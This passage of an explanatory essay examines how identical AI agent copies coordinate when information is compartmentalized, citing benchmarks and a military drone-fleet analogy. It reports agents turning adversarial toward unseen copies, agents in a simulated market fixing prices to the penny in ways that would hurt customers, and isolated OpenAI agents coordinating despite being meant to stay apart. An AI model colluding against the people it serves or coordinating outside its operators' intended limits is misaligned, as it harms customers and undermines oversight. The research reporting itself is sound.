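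The strictest form of compartmentalization also hides the existence of the other instances. In an Anthropic test, three copies of one model each received orders to convert the same program into a different programming language, and at first none of them knew about the others. All the models tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing their work, and they began to act as opponents.

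Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. The improvement was not steady, because Mythos models often shut the others out before making peace.

The three copies had conflicting orders, so better information alone could not have let them all succeed. But the hostility began with a mistake about who the others were and what they wanted. A drone that meets an unknown aircraft near its target could make the same mistake. The copies in Anthropic's test could write to one another and often asked a human to step in, whereas drones whose communications are jammed might be unable to do either.

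### When copies make the same choice

As in the example of the two landing sites, Anthropic found that sameness could either hurt or help.

When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name. In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked agents in another experiment to each create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

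Agents can stop everyone from working when they make the same demands on a shared resource, though matching names do little harm. In one experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all asked repeatedly, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A hundred drones that all lost contact at once might similarly overload a radio channel as each tried to reach headquarters.

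Being identical helped the agents when they did best by acting alike. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each sold the same product and tried to maximize its own profit. Those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Those with no direct channel still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list, which would have hurt customers. They could coordinate this way because they all saw the same list, and a compartmentalized fleet would have fewer such shared sources.

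Dividing information among identical agents may reduce the harm caused by their similarity. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more in their behavior than its test agents, which started with identical instructions. Drones with different orders would probably be less likely to make the same mistake at once, though a weakness in their shared model would still affect them all.

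Telling some copies to disagree is a less reliable remedy. In HiddenBench, adding one dissenter to a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49%. The same change lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 89% to 31%, apparently because its groups were already sharing the facts and the dissenter disrupted the discussion.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Many of these results come from models that their makers have since replaced. Silo-Bench tested three open-weight models, and newer models have surpassed all of them, so a fleet could now be more capable than the ones it measured.

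A newer paper, *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), examined CooperBench's tasks and found that 183 of the 652 were defective. Some tested for things the instructions never mentioned, and in others the two features were incompatible. On the remaining 469 tasks, a single GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 66% of the time and a pair 59%. Working as a pair therefore cut GPT-5.5's success rate by about 11%, whereas it had cut GPT-5's by about half.

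Some of that improvement may come from the software around the models, since the later pairs seem to have had a better way to exchange code. Progress also differs between models. Du and colleagues compared setups running Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks. One agent completed 26, while an ordinary pair completed 13.

The table lists the tests that compared groups with a single agent. The tasks differ, so comparisons between rows for the same test are the most informative.

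| Test | Model | One agent with everything | Group with the facts or work divided | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench | Average of 15 models | 81% | 30% | 63% |
| HiddenBench | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 98% | 67% | 32% |
| Anthropic's hidden profiles | Other Claude models | Near 100% | 17–36% | About 64–83% |
| Anthropic's hidden profiles | Mythos 5 | Near 100% | About 85% | About 15% |
| CooperBench, all tasks | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 50% | About 25% | About half |
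| CooperBench, 469 valid tasks | GPT-5.5 | 66% | 59% | 11% |
| CooperBench, 47 valid tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 28% | 50% |

The best models have narrowed the gap, but the improvement came late and unevenly. Anthropic's other models also scored near 100% when given all the facts, so solving a problem alone did not mean that a model could solve it in a group.

A broader test from October 2026 still found a large loss. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built problems from real contracts, financial filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, they identified a minimal set of facts, all needed for the answer. Dividing these facts among a team lowered success by an average of 22.9 percentage points across eight models, compared with giving them all to one agent. Success fell by another 19.9 points when the members had to find the facts in longer documents. Agents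 thus have trouble both passing on the important facts and recognizing them.

In follow-up experiments with a set of tax problems, some team members held none of the necessary facts. Giving those members documents to read lowered the team's success from about 70% to 22%, because their messages misled the agent that made the decision. When Park and colleagues deleted these messages, success returned to 69%. Keeping irrelevant material away from agents can therefore help a team, as it did in Xu and colleagues' need-to-know system.

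The other experiment used financial problems in which one member held nearly all the necessary facts. Teams in which a coordinator asked the questions fell further behind teams whose members took turns, because the coordinator's questions were too narrow to bring out everything that member knew. The researchers then added public labels that named the kinds of facts each member held, along with an instruction to report on each kind. This cut the extra deficit from 15.5 points to 5.9. A fleet could use similar labels to show which instance to ask about a subject without revealing the facts, but someone who captured one instance would also learn from the labels which to capture next.

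Training can also help. Park and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding only the team's final decision. Its average score in teams of four rose from 26% to 41% on financial problems it had not seen, and more of the members took part in the discussion. In a separate experiment, a model trained on one kind of contract problem was then tested on merger agreements. Every team member took part, but the score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

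### More sharing, fixed rules and separate work

Some of the best results came from agents that shared more. GPT-5.5 teams with a leader, a shared task list and shared notes solved 74% of the valid CooperBench tasks, more than a single agent did. An operator who strictly divided information among agents would have to give up much of what made those teams successful.

Similarly, *CoCoBench* (August 2026), a test in which agents plan physical tasks, found that communication between separate agents made up for only part of what they lost without a central view. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady as the teams grew, while weaker models declined more sharply.

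Fixed rules can replace some of the shared knowledge. Du and colleagues built a system in which agents propose rules after something goes wrong and the software enforces them. One rule requires a review, with fresh test results, before an agent changes code that others rely on. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents using this system completed 28 of the 47 tasks, compared with 13 for ordinary pairs and 26 for a single agent.

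The rules also helped new agents that had not taken part in learning them. These agents passed 25% of tests with no inherited rules, 35% with the rules as text, and 41% when the software enforced the rules. A fleet could share general procedures like these without telling any instance another group's secrets. These procedures would work best for problems that had come up before.

Agents running newer models have also worked in ways that require less coordination. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. Groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files and then failed to combine most of their changes. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview combined far more, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents edited the same files and still combined most of their work. All the games were poor, including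 those from the groups that cooperated more smoothly.

The agents chose to compartmentalize their work by keeping to separate files, which works when a job divides cleanly. In another experiment, Anthropic compared 45 agents that shared a forum with agents that searched separately for flaws in software. In the code that both groups searched, they found similar numbers of flaws per unit of computing. Only the agents with a forum could move to more promising places.

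### Tests with limited messages

Nearly all of these experiments let agents share any information with one another. A compartmentalized fleet would restrict this, so the results could understate how much its performance would suffer. They could also overstate it, because the researchers deliberately scattered facts the group needed among the agents, which a sensible operator would try to avoid.

A few tests come closer to the conditions of a divided fleet. Park and colleagues limited the length of messages on 53 legal problems. With GPT-5.5, raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased success from 55% to 79%, and doubling it to 256 brought no further gain. A fleet might therefore manage with brief messages, as McEntire's experiments also suggested. But the test restricted only the length of messages, so the agents could still choose which facts to send.

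The card game Hanabi also restricts the content of messages. Players can see one another's cards but not their own, and they may give only a few hints about color or number. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026) reports that AI coding agents playing with copies of themselves scored up to 21.93 out of 25. Earlier systems based on language models had reached 17.5 and 13.33. Only the most capable models did this well, and programs designed specifically for coordination still scored higher.

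Hanabi provides some of the best evidence that copies of a strong agent can work together when each lacks facts the other has and cannot ask for them. A hint can convey more than its literal meaning if both players reason about it the same way. But Hanabi's designers chose hints that are sufficient for the game, and every player knows all the possible cards, whereas nobody in the radar raid had planned a signal for a truck towing a radar away.

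Operators also cannot assume that agents will stay apart. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate began coordinating.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

No experiment described here combines need-to-know rules, unexpected events and capture, but a simulation of the radar raid could. In some fleets every drone would have the whole plan, in others the drones would be divided into cells of ten, and in the rest each drone would have only its own orders. Within each arrangement, some fleets could send any message, some only messages from a permitted list, and some none.

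Some raids would go as planned, some would include a storm that the fallback rule covered, and some would include an event the plan did not mention. Partway through, the experimenters would hand a random drone to an opposing AI, which could read the drone's memory, run copies of it and send messages with its keys. They would record how many stations the fleet disabled and how many of the remaining targets the opponent could identify.

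To find out whether being identical helps, the experimenters would repeat the raids with mixed fleets of different models that performed equally well alone. If dividing the orders hurt the performance of identical fleets only a little but that of mixed fleets much more, identical reasoning would be making up for some of the missing facts. If it hurt both about equally, and both recovered when the drones could talk freely, the missing facts would be the main cause of the decline.

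A test of good design would need two teams. One would choose the cells, permitted messages and backup rules. The other would invent the unexpected events and keep them secret so that the first team couldn't prepare for them. If a design still disabled most of the stations while exposing few of them, that result would support the view that an operator can settle the tradeoff in advance.

The experimenters would have to run the simulation many times. They would need about 900 raids under each condition, for example, to reliably tell a success rate of 85% from one of 80%. They would also have to repeat the experiment as models improved, since results can differ greatly from one generation of models to the next.
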